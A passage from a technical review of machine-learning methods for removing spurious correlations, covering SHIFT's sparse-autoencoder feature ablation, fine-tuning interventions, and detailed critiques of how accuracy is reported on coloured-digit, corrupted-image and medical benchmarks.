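2. Estimate how much the classifier's output $m$ would change if each feature were set to zero, which is $m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$. Gradients give an approximate answer for many features at once.
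3. Show a person the texts that activate each influential feature. The person judges whether the feature is relevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. As an option, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below gives the share of answers that are correct when scored by the person's gender instead of their profession, so the ideal is 50%.

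| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Standard training's accuracies for profession and gender add up to 149.3%, almost the maximum of 150% for two equally common classes. The classifier had learned to fit the training data nearly perfectly, but mostly by predicting gender rather than profession. With retraining, SHIFT came very close to matching a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses. It needed the sparse features to do this. Removing individual neurons (single numbers in the activations) instead raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%, even when the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons.

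Later work has improved parts of the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoders with ones specialised for rarer concepts and raised profession accuracy by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trained a sparse linear classifier on the features to choose which ones to inspect. Across three language models, this approach had accuracy similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's. It also left fewer features to inspect and took much less computing time on large models.

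The person using SHIFT must understand the task well enough to recognise an irrelevant feature, but does not have to suspect gender beforehand. Gender is a favourable test case, though, because it is easy to recognise from a few example texts. A subtle difference in writing style between two sources of biographies would be much harder to spot.

### When fine-tuning data contain the correlation throughout

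A language model can also pick up an unwanted pattern during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrower dataset. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning for this problem. As in SHIFT, a person identifies directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. But the removal happens throughout fine-tuning, not after it. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the program replaces each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

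$$\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

which has no component along $\mathbf{v}$. The model then has to fit the training data without that direction, so it has more reason to learn the intended pattern. The removal does not require changing the data, but it depends on finding the right directions. If other directions also carry the concept, the model can still learn it from them.

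Inoculation prompting (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes the training prompts instead. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Suppose every positive restaurant review in the training data mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The instruction could tell the model to treat any mention of ambiance as a sign of a good review. The model can then fit the pattern by following the instruction, so it is less likely to learn to rely on ambiance when the instruction is absent. Developers have to notice the pattern before they can write the instruction.

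*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used restaurant reviews with the same correlation. It is a useful comparison because most of its methods add no information about which feature is intended. Consistency training encourages a language model to give similar answers across different samples or phrasings. Typically the model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels.

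They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rate the sentiment of reviews, after deleting every positive review that did not mention ambiance and every negative one that did. They then applied consistency training and tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern, measuring how often the ratings followed the mention of ambiance. The models relied less on ambiance after consistency training in about half of 173 runs, no more often than expected by chance. This is unsurprising, since a model that has learned the shortcut will also use it to label the new examples.

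Two of the seven methods do use outside information. They pair a plain prompt with one that contains a misleading cue, so someone has to know which cue should not matter. Training the model to give both prompts the same answer reduced its reliance on ambiance in 14 of 20 runs, and by 13.2 percentage points on average across all 20. Training its internal activations to match on both prompts reduced reliance in only 6 of 20 runs, and raised it by 9.5 points on average. With so few runs, neither result is clearly different from chance.

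### Unnoticed and overlapping features

People can't mark a spurious feature they haven't noticed, such as the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, so Ross and colleagues propose marking pixels automatically. They train a network normally, mark the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, train another network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeat. A person then inspects the finished networks and chooses one. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round was enough to recover ordinary MNIST accuracy without any human marks, although some networks in later rounds went back to using the squares.

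Marking or naming the core feature also means that nobody has to notice the spurious one. Telling CLIP to look for birds excludes the background, a watermark in the corner and anything else away from the bird. Balanced labels give less protection. If all the waterbird photographs came from one camera that leaves a faint tint, a set that balances birds and backgrounds but reuses those photographs would still have the tint in every waterbird image, and the retrained last layer could rely on it. With SHIFT, a person could find a similar spurious feature in text by reading through the autoencoder's features, but only if the autoencoder captures it. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

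Marks and phrases are much less useful when the intended and spurious features occupy the same pixels. For a red 0 on a black background, marking the strokes as irrelevant penalises the use of both shape and colour, while marking them as relevant allows both. Petryk and colleagues state this limit for their own method, using the example of judging a person's age when race is the spurious feature. Tao and Shokri kept their added squares off the marked region, so their experiments do not test overlap.

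Labelled examples can separate features that share pixels. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, some networks got every image in the worst group wrong, but a new classifier trained on their internal features with balanced labels still recognised the digits almost as well as possible. Removing internal features can also work, provided the autoencoder represents the two properties separately. A feature that responds to the word "midwife" carries information about both gender and profession, so the classifier either loses evidence about the job or keeps some information about gender.

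## How accuracy is measured on coloured digits and corrupted images

More than one dataset is called "Colored MNIST", and a score of 70% can be close to the best possible on one and far below it on another. Papers also differ in how they colour the test images, which network they train and how they choose their settings. For most methods that work under complete correlation, only the inventors have published results, so comparing two methods usually means comparing numbers from two papers.

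### Datasets that share a name

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBias and Biased MNIST, a dataset that colours the background behind each digit. In Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues colour the digit itself. Darlow and colleagues tested LAD on both kinds of dataset, using the ReBias code to colour the backgrounds and Nam and colleagues' LfF recipe to colour the digits.

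The bias ratio alone doesn't determine how hard these datasets are. At a ratio of 99.5%, standard training scored 35.34% on coloured digits in Nam and colleagues' experiments. It scored 73.04% on digits with coloured backgrounds when Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran the ReBias code in *RC2020 Report*. The experiments also used different types of network, so they don't show whether the colouring or the network causes the gap.

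Small changes in the ratio also have large effects. Chakraborty and Das reported these accuracies on digits with coloured backgrounds, with test colours unrelated to the digit:

| Bias ratio | Conflicting images per 60,000 | Standard training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.17% | 21.11% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 48.55% | 61.99% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 73.04% | 75.79% |
| 99% | 600 | 88.05% | 87.61% |
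| 95% | 3,000 | 96.87% | 96.54% |

ReBias helps only when conflicting images are very rare. It clearly improves accuracy at a bias ratio of 99.9% but not at 99%, so whether a test shows an improvement depends on the ratio used. The shade of the colour matters much less. When Nam and colleagues varied each image's colour randomly around the colour of its class, at four noise levels, the accuracy of standard training stayed between 49.66% and 50.97% at a bias ratio of 99%.

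Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), who introduced IRM, built a Colored MNIST with two classes, digits 0–4 and 5–9. They flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect shape classifier matches only 75% of them. A score of 70% is therefore excellent on this version, though it would be poor on the ten-class one. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. The two-class version also tests a different problem, because its correlation is partial and the difference between its training environments is evidence that colour is unreliable. Lin and colleagues' two-world experiment follows the two-class design for the dataset whose core feature is shape.

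The name "Biased MNIST" is ambiguous too. Jung and colleagues use it for a dataset with five spurious features, including background texture and added letters. Their method scored 49.48% on it, and standard training scored 36.8%. SpuCo, a collection of datasets with spurious correlations, includes another version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. Its users can set the strength and variability of the colour, add wrong labels, and group the digits into classes. With five equal classes and one colour for each, a classifier that used only colour would score 20% on images whose colour is independent of class, compared with 10% for ten classes.

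### Three versions of corrupted CIFAR-10

The corruptions used in corrupted CIFAR-10 vary between papers. Nam and colleagues made two sets of corruption types. Lee and colleagues, who introduced DisEnt, made another by combining six types from set 1 with four from set 2.

| Version | Types of damage |
|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, set 1 | snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation, saturation |
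| Nam and colleagues, set 2 | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise; Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; no damage |
| DisEnt version | frost, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, saturation; Gaussian and impulse noise; Gaussian and defocus blur |

The DisEnt paper tested LfF on all three versions with about 0.5% conflicting images. LfF scored 33.95% on set 1, 35.07% on set 2 and 28.57% on the paper's own version. DisEnt scored about seven points lower on that version than on the other two.

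Severity affects accuracy at least as much. The programs that corrupt the images have five levels of severity, and the DisEnt team used the highest. Nam and colleagues compared four levels of difficulty, and their main results come from the hardest. On set 1 at a bias ratio of 99%, accuracy fell from 35.37% at the easiest level to 22.72% at the hardest with standard training, and from 52.12% to 41.37% with LfF. Darlow and colleagues used the corruption types in set 1 but do not state the severity.

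The DisEnt paper's main results give 36.49% accuracy for the full method with 1% conflicting images, but its ablation gives 52.31% for what is described as the same setting.

### Why LAD's 39.93% and Jung and colleagues' 28.44% cannot be ranked

Both scores are for corrupted CIFAR-10 at a bias ratio of 100%, and LAD's is 11.49 points higher. However, the two teams probably used different images. Jung and colleagues list the ten corruption types in set 1 in their appendix, but they also direct readers to the DisEnt repository for the data. Their ReBias scores and margins of error are identical to those in the DisEnt paper, so they evidently treated the two datasets as the same.

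Their own runs of LfF also suggest that they used the DisEnt version. With 0.5% to 5% conflicting images, their LfF scores were about two to three points below the DisEnt team's results on the DisEnt version, but eight to twelve points below that team's results on set 1.

No simple correction would make the two scores comparable, because the direction of the difference between the datasets depends on the training method. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, standard training did worse on set 1 (17.93%, from Nam and colleagues) than on the DisEnt version (23.08%), whereas LfF did better on set 1. Darlow and colleagues also used a ResNet-20, while Jung and colleagues used a ResNet-18.

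LAD may well be the better method here, because its lead over LfF is larger than the five-point difference between LfF's scores on set 1 and the DisEnt version. But severity alone changed LfF's score by almost 11 points. Ranking the two methods would require running both on the same images with the same network and test.

### What a colour classifier scores on each test

Papers use four main kinds of test, and a classifier that relies only on the spurious feature scores differently on them. The table assumes that the classes are equally common and that each has its own colour.

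| Test | Colours in the test images | Colour classifier, ten classes | Colour classifier, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | every combination of label and colour equally common | 10% | 50% |
| Constant | the same colour in every image | 10% | 50% |
| Always mismatched | never the colour that went with the label in training | 0% | 0% |
| Worst group | lowest accuracy over all combinations | 0% | 0% |

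Darlow and colleagues call the constant test "conditioned", and Nam and colleagues call the always-mismatched test "bias-conflicting". When the colour is constant, a classifier that relies only on colour gives every image the same label, so its score is the share of images that have that label. In the MNIST test set, this share ranges from 8.9% for the digit 5 to 11.4% for the digit 1. Standard training scored 10.64% and 9.90% in Darlow and colleagues' constant tests, which is what a classifier that relies only on colour would get.

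Random guessing averages 10% accuracy with ten classes and 50% with two, even when no test image has the colour its class had in training. On such a test with ten classes, a score of 5% is therefore worse than guessing but better than relying on colour alone, which would score 0%.

With ten classes, the scores on independent and mismatched images are related by

$$A_{\text{independent}} = 0.1 \times A_{\text{aligned}} + 0.9 \times A_{\text{mismatched}}$$

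At a bias ratio of 99.5%, Nam and colleagues report that standard training scored 35.34% on images with independent colours and 28.15% on images with mismatched ones. Aligned images make up a tenth of the independent-colour test, so these figures imply an accuracy of about 100% on aligned images. LfF scored 63.39% and 63.49%, which implies only about 62.5% on aligned images. LfF more than doubled the accuracy on mismatched digits, but its network got over a third of the aligned images wrong. The drop in accuracy on aligned images has little effect on the independent-colour score because they are such a small share of that test.

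In a two-class test set where the spurious attribute is independent of the class, half the images are aligned. A classifier that relies entirely on that attribute gets all of them right and scores 50%. BFFHQ has two classes, so the DisEnt paper tests only on its mismatched faces.

Worst-group accuracy is easiest to interpret when there are few groups. Waterbirds has four, but ten digits in ten colours form a hundred groups, with about a hundred test images in each. If a classifier had a 2% chance of error on each image, accuracy on its worst group would typically be about 94% by chance.

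### Why standard training scored 0.00%

Darlow and colleagues say they drew the colours in their independent test at random. Standard training should have scored about 10%, since a tenth of the digits would have their training colour, but it scored 0.00% on coloured backgrounds and 0.01% on coloured digits. A network that has learned to classify red images as 0 would get at least some red 0s right, so the test must have contained almost no images with their training colour, unless the figures are wrong.

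The instructions for the ReBias code show how to set the correlation for training but do not mention one for the test. Chakraborty and Das ran the code unmodified and describe an unbiased test set with a correlation setting of 0.1, meaning that each digit appears in its associated colour 10% of the time. A network limited to one pixel at a time, and so to little information except colour, scored exactly 10% on this test after training with a 99.9% correlation. Jung and colleagues got a similar score, 12.53%, with standard training on fully correlated coloured digits.

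Under the recipe Chakraborty and Das give, a correlation of 0 means that no digit ever gets its own colour, so colour reliably shows which digit an image is not, even though they describe this setting as completely unbiased. If Darlow and colleagues set the test correlation to 0 to remove the bias, they would have created a test in which colour never matches the digit. That would fit their results, but nothing they published confirms it.

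The mistake would hardly affect LAD's own scores on digits. If LAD is 98.82% accurate on mismatched backgrounds and at least as accurate on matching ones, its accuracy on independent colours is between 98.82% and 98.94%. The mistake would affect the comparison with other methods, because their scores include images with matching colours and LAD would have been tested on a harder set. For example, ReBias's 22.7% at a bias ratio of 99.9% corresponds to about 14% on mismatched images if it gets all the matching ones right.

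### How Darlow and colleagues calculated LAD's gains

The abstract of the LAD paper reports gains of 76.12%, 35.47% and 8.27% on the three datasets. These are differences in percentage points between LAD at a bias ratio of 100% and another method at a lower ratio. The paper's results also include the same rivals at other ratios, which give very different gains:

| Dataset | LAD at 100% | Score subtracted | Reported gain | Gain over the same rival at other ratios |
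|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured backgrounds | 98.82% | 22.7% (ReBias at 99.9%) | 76.12 | 10.72 at 99% |
| Coloured digits | 98.86% | 63.39% (LfF at 99.5%) | 35.47 | 24.85 at 99%, 13.47 at 95% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 39.93% | 31.66% (LfF at 99.5%) | 8.27 | −1.44 at 99%, −20.02 at 95% |

For each dataset, the abstract uses the rival's lowest listed score, from the highest bias ratio available. That is reasonable if the aim is to test as close as possible to a 100% bias ratio. But the gain of 76.12 points depends heavily on ReBias having only 60 conflicting images to learn from. With 600, the gain would have been less than 11 points. The abstract also omits a caveat that Darlow and colleagues give beside their results, that the methods are "not directly comparable" because ReBias and LfF assume that some training images are free of the bias.

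The competing methods had an advantage in training data, since LAD had no conflicting images. On coloured digits, LAD probably had an advantage in its network, since its final classifier was a ResNet-20 trained on randomly shifted and rotated images, while Nam and colleagues used a small fully connected network without shifting or rotating the images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, both teams used a ResNet-20 with random crops and mirror flips, so the network is less of a concern there.

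### Comparisons under equal conditions

The fairest comparison for LAD is standard training with the same ResNet-20, with both trained at a bias ratio of 100%. In the constant test, where the expected score of a colour classifier is known, LAD scored 84.71 points higher on coloured backgrounds and 88.44 points higher on coloured digits. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 30.40 points higher. These gains are larger than those in the abstract, and they measure what LAD adds to a network trained on the same images.

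The other main comparison at 100% is Jung and colleagues' test of several methods on the same images, which did not include LAD.

LAD's 98.86% on coloured digits is slightly higher than Jung and colleagues' 96.16%, but the difference is probably mostly due to the networks. Jung and colleagues used a fully connected network with three hidden layers. Nam and colleagues trained a network of that kind on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels, and it reached only 96.41%. Jung and colleagues' method therefore nearly matched what such a network achieves without any spurious correlation. LAD also came close to what a ResNet can reach on ordinary digits, so it is hard to tell from coloured MNIST which method removes colour better.

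The same kind of ceiling can be used to measure how far LAD is from solving corrupted CIFAR-10. When Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on set 1 with the damage unrelated to the object, it scored 80.00%. When trained on Darlow and colleagues' fully correlated images, a standard classifier scored 12.16% and LAD scored 39.93%, so LAD closed about 41% of the gap between standard training and the ceiling. This comparison assumes that Darlow and colleagues used the same severity of damage as Nam and colleagues, and an independent test.

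Results for a single method also vary between papers, even on datasets built by nearly the same recipe. On coloured digits with about 0.5% conflicting images, LfF scored as follows:

| Who ran LfF | Accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, its inventors | 63.39% | 1.97 |
| The DisEnt team | 52.50% | 2.43 |
| Jung and colleagues | 66.54% | 3.80 |

The scores differ between papers by up to 14 points, several times the variation within each paper. The DisEnt experiments held back some images from training, which left 249 conflicting images instead of 300 and may explain part of the difference. A standard deviation measures only the variation between repeated runs in one laboratory, so it greatly understates the uncertainty in comparisons across papers.

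### Choosing settings when the validation images share the correlation

Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as the number of steps in LAD's walk. They normally try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images, which they hold back from training. If the validation images have the same spurious correlation, this can select a classifier that relies on it.

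Suppose the bias ratio is $r$ in both training and validation. A classifier that uses only colour has a validation accuracy of $r$. A classifier that uses only shape has the same accuracy $s$ whatever the colours are. Validation therefore favours shape only if

$$s > r$$

For LAD's digit classifiers, $s$ is about 98.8%, so a colour classifier would score higher in validation at any bias ratio above that. Corrupted photographs are harder to recognise, so the threshold is lower. If the best object classifier scores 80%, a classifier based on image damage would score higher at any ratio above 80%. Under complete correlation, $r$ is 100%, so no shape classifier can score higher than the colour classifier.

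Validation on images with the same correlation as the training set can hide differences between methods. Chakraborty and Das tested four networks trained at a bias ratio of 99.9%, and all four scored 100% on such images. When the colours were independent of the digits, the network that saw only single pixels scored 10%, standard training 10.17%, an older correction method called RUBi 10.36%, and ReBias 21.11%.

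#### How LAD's settings were found

Darlow and colleagues chose LAD's settings with what they call a "brief" search and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data. They do not say whether the held-back images had the same correlation as the training set. If those images did, choosing settings by accuracy would have favoured skipping the walk, because the final classifier could then use colour and score close to 100%. A successful walk leaves a shape classifier that makes a few mistakes.

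Darlow and colleagues nevertheless chose a walk of several steps for every dataset, so they probably used some other information. They may have had validation images with independent colours, or they may have judged the edited pictures by eye. Either would be reasonable in a laboratory, but a user with only fully correlated images would lack such validation images, and judging pictures by eye requires knowing what should change. They also do not report how much LAD's accuracy depends on the number of steps, so its accuracy with poorly chosen settings is unknown.

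Choosing which version of a network to keep during training raises the same problem. For ReBias on fully correlated corrupted CIFAR-10, Jung and colleagues report 21.93% accuracy in their main results and 14.40% at the end of training. They do not explain the difference, but keeping an earlier version of the network could produce a gap that large. Choosing that version would require a way to recognise that it was better, which accuracy on correlated images does not provide.

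#### DivDis and tuning on the training distribution

Lee and colleagues claim that users can tune DivDis using only labelled images from the training distribution. They tried many combinations of the two weights in its objective and measured average accuracy on held-back training data, as well as average and worst-group accuracy on the target data. The three measures rose and fell together, so choosing the weights with the highest accuracy on the held-back training data gave nearly the best worst-group accuracy on the target data.

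However, they showed this on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images break the correlation, and found a similar trend on CelebA. On ordinary Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background scores about 95% on held-out training data, so one that also recognises the birds can do better. On the fully correlated version, the background classifier would score 100%.

Under complete correlation, held-back training data can still reveal when DivDis's penalty on similar predictions is too strong, but not when it is too weak. Too strong a penalty may stop the heads from fitting the training labels, which lowers accuracy on held-back images, whereas with too weak a penalty both heads may learn the background and still score 100%. A few labelled images from the target distribution would reveal both problems, and DivDis already uses 16 such labels by default to choose between its heads.

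#### How much tuning changes the scores

Lee and colleagues also compare each method's worst-group accuracy when it is tuned for the worst group and when it is tuned for average accuracy. They use ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA, and take the figures for the other methods from earlier work. Those methods include CVaR DRO, which trains mainly on the examples with the highest loss, and JTT, which trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

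| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 36.1% |

LfF lost 33.9 points on Waterbirds and 52.8 on CelebA when the researchers tuned it for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. These losses are larger than most of the differences between methods. JTT was best on both datasets with worst-group tuning, but DivDis was best on both with average tuning. DivDis scored 55.0% on CelebA with both kinds of tuning, which was the lowest CelebA score when all methods had worst-group tuning.

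Tuning a classifier for accuracy on the worst group requires validation images from every group, labelled with both the class and the spurious feature. When the correlation is complete, the training data contain no images in which the two are mismatched, so researchers have to get them elsewhere. They could also train on those images, for example by refitting a network's last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. A method that learns from fully correlated images but depends on balanced validation images has therefore used outside information, and a fair comparison would use the same images for the other methods.

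## What the benchmarks do not test

Most benchmarks built from coloured digits or corrupted photographs have one spurious feature that is present in every image and easier to learn than the core feature, and their test labels always follow the harder feature. A method can score well by relying on any of these regularities and then fail on data that lack them.

### The easier feature is always the spurious one

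Researchers usually score a classifier only on the harder feature, such as the digit's shape. A method that discards the easiest feature therefore looks as good as one that identifies which feature is spurious. Scoring the same classifier on colour as well would reveal the difference with little extra work, because only the test labels change. Marks and colleagues did something similar when they scored their professions classifier by gender, but neither LAD nor the image-generating method of Jung and colleagues has a published score of this kind.

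Standard training already finds the core feature when it is easier to learn than the spurious one, so the reverse task matters little to users who know that this is true of their data. Users who don't know can't find out by testing on held-back images with the same correlation, so they may apply a correction that their data don't need.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured how much debiasing methods reduce accuracy when there is no spurious correlation to correct. On digits whose colours were unrelated to the labels, standard training reached 94.14% accuracy, compared with 70.19% for LfF and 75.24% for DisEnt. On corrupted CIFAR-10, with the corruption unrelated to the object, LfF lowered accuracy from 67.91% to 52.04%. When colour does not predict the label, LfF's first network learns the digits themselves, and the method then gives little weight to the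 images most useful for learning them. LAD's walk might similarly change the digit's shape, but Darlow and colleagues tested LAD only under complete correlation.

### Several spurious features at once

*Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* introduced Biased MNIST because coloured digits test only one spurious feature. In the original version (2021), each image is a 3 × 3 grid with the digit in one cell. Seven other properties are correlated with the digit, including its colour, its position in the grid, and the shapes in the other cells. The default bias level for each property is 70% in training and 10% in testing, where 10% means no correlation.

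On the version with five spurious features, Jung and colleagues' method scored 49.48%, well above the 36.8% of standard training but far below the 96.16% it scored on digits with a single colour correlation. An earlier method called PGI scored 48.6%, but Jung and colleagues took that figure from another paper, so a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that their method is better. A method that uses group labels scored only 19.2%. This may be partly because there are so many groups. If each of the five features takes ten values, there are a million combinations of digit and features, far more than the number of images in MNIST.

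*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) added a left colour and a right colour to each digit. Most of the methods it tested relied more on the left colour than the right. A single-colour benchmark could not show this difference.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a classifier rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures for training classifiers to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car type in 95% of training images. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from images like the training ones to images where one or both features conflict with the label. Group DRO is a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

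| Method | Spurious features labelled in training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | none | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the background alone, group DRO nearly eliminated reliance on the background but more than doubled reliance on the object compared with standard training. Methods that infer the spurious feature from early training also struggle, because networks learn the background and the object at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. A method that inspects the network after one pass therefore mostly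 corrects for the background.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the core feature and $s_j$ the strength of spurious feature $j$. When the core feature is intact, the classifier is right exactly when

$$s_c + \sum_{j \text{ agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j \text{ conflicts}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums run over the spurious features that training has not yet neutralised. Suppose the core has strength 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. If only the object conflicts, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier is right because the background outvotes the object. Once training neutralises the background, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. The rule also holds under complete correlation, where each strength is the square of the feature's size.

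In this model, neutralising another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms another group. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two spurious features, a background and a watermark. Neutralising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. In a test with eight spurious features, neutralising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four conflicted.

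Methods that handle one spurious feature are still useful, because removing the strongest few may be enough. Under the model, a classifier gets every group right once the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious features combined. But worst-group accuracy alone would not show which users a partial correction harms.

### Features that are hard to edit separately

A program can recolour a digit without changing its shape. Few real features are so easy to separate, and Alavi's experiments show how much that ease of separation matters. In these experiments, a language model identifies likely spurious features from a classifier's mistakes. The method then edits the training images, either with exact operations, such as pasting the same bird onto a new background, or with a text-guided image editor.

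| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. On CelebA faces, where gender is the spurious feature and hair colour is the label, no exact edit exists. Training with generated edits scored 42.8% there, slightly below the 44.8% for standard training.

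Edits that change the core feature but keep the old label can do more harm. In the bird photographs, when training neutralised only the background, introducing this error into 5% of the edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a simulation where the remaining spurious features were complete, one wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced it to zero. The wrong edit pairs the core feature of one class with the label of the other, so a linear classifier that fits every example has to ignore the core feature and use the remaining features. Regularisation restored some tolerance to wrong edits in that simulation.

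The older benchmarks include some overlap between the features, in coloured strokes and pixelated photographs. But pixelation also destroys detail, so a method could score low on corrupted CIFAR-10 either because it failed to separate the features or because too little of the object was left to learn from.

### How strong the correlation is and how many images carry it

A bias ratio describes a dataset well when every image carries the spurious feature. Kuang and colleagues argue that natural datasets need two measures. The *magnitude* of a feature value $a$, such as "red", is how far it shifts the distribution of labels $y$:

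$$\rho_a = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y) \,\|\, P(y \mid a)\big)$$

The *prevalence* is the share of examples that contain any value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

For ten equally common digits at a bias ratio of 99.5%, each colour has a magnitude of about 4.4, using natural logarithms. Under complete correlation the magnitude is infinite, because each colour occurs with only one of the ten labels. The prevalence is 1 in both cases, since every digit has a colour that is informative about its label.

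In COCO, a large collection of web photographs, skateboards are correlated with men, but few pictures contain a skateboard. Suppose half the pictures show men, 5% contain a skateboard, and everyone with a skateboard is a man. Seeing a skateboard then makes it certain that the picture shows a man, but seeing none only lowers the probability from 50% to about 47%. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues calculated a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending risk scores in which race is the spurious feature. The usual benchmarks all scored 1.

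They then built coloured digits with different combinations of magnitude and prevalence. These are accuracies on balanced test images:

| Training correlation | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Strong, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
| Weak, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% |

The two corrections help in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks, but do considerable harm in the others. When colour doesn't indicate the digit in most images, LfF's first network learns digits from those images, and the method then gives them little weight. Kuang and colleagues largely fixed this by shuffling patches of each image in the first network's input, which destroys the digit's shape. Shuffling raised LfF's accuracy on digits with unrelated colours from 70.19% to 93.18%. But it builds in the assumption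 that shape is the core feature, so it would be the wrong fix if the label referred to colour.

Despite these results, fully correlated benchmarks can be realistic. When each label's data comes from a different source, as in the COVID X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues examined, the prevalence can be 1. Web photographs are more likely to have a low prevalence. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets highly biased data, and suggest that data consisting mostly of conflicting examples may need no correction. A user would still have to find out which kind of data they have.

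### Complete correlation in breast scans

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created complete correlations in real medical images by choosing which patients to include. They used MRI scans of more than 900 people with breast cancer. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task is to decide whether a slice contains a tumour. To tie the label to ethnicity, for example, they took slices with tumours only from Caucasian patients and slices without tumours only from Asian patients. The validation images had the same correlation, but the test images came from 150 randomly chosen patients.

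They repeated this with other properties and trained two pretrained networks on each dataset. These are the accuracies for one of them, a ResNet-50:

| Property tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Planned type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Magnetic field strength of the scanner | 99% | 52% |
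| Vertical orientation of the image | 100% | 52% |

All five correlations held in every training example, but only those involving field strength and orientation reduced accuracy to near chance. When Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients, validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few passes through the data, but test accuracy stayed near 50%. The networks had learned to classify every image from the weaker scanner as a tumour and every image from the stronger one as healthy.

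The other properties are presumably harder to detect in a slice than the tumour is. The bias ratio alone therefore does not predict the harm in real images either, and a benchmark built only from colours would suggest that complete correlation is always disastrous. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 properties but report only some of them, so the table does not show how common harmful ones are.

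Field strength is a much harder case than colour for methods that rely on human guidance. It affects the whole image, so nobody can mark a region to ignore. Won and colleagues say that people cannot tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye, so a person judging edited images could not see whether an edit had changed the field strength. But the hospital's records list the field strength, so checking them for properties that match the labels could reveal the problem before training.

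Won and colleagues tested only standard training. Whether LAD, disagreeing classifiers or generated images would help on these scans is unknown.

### Small networks and large pretrained ones

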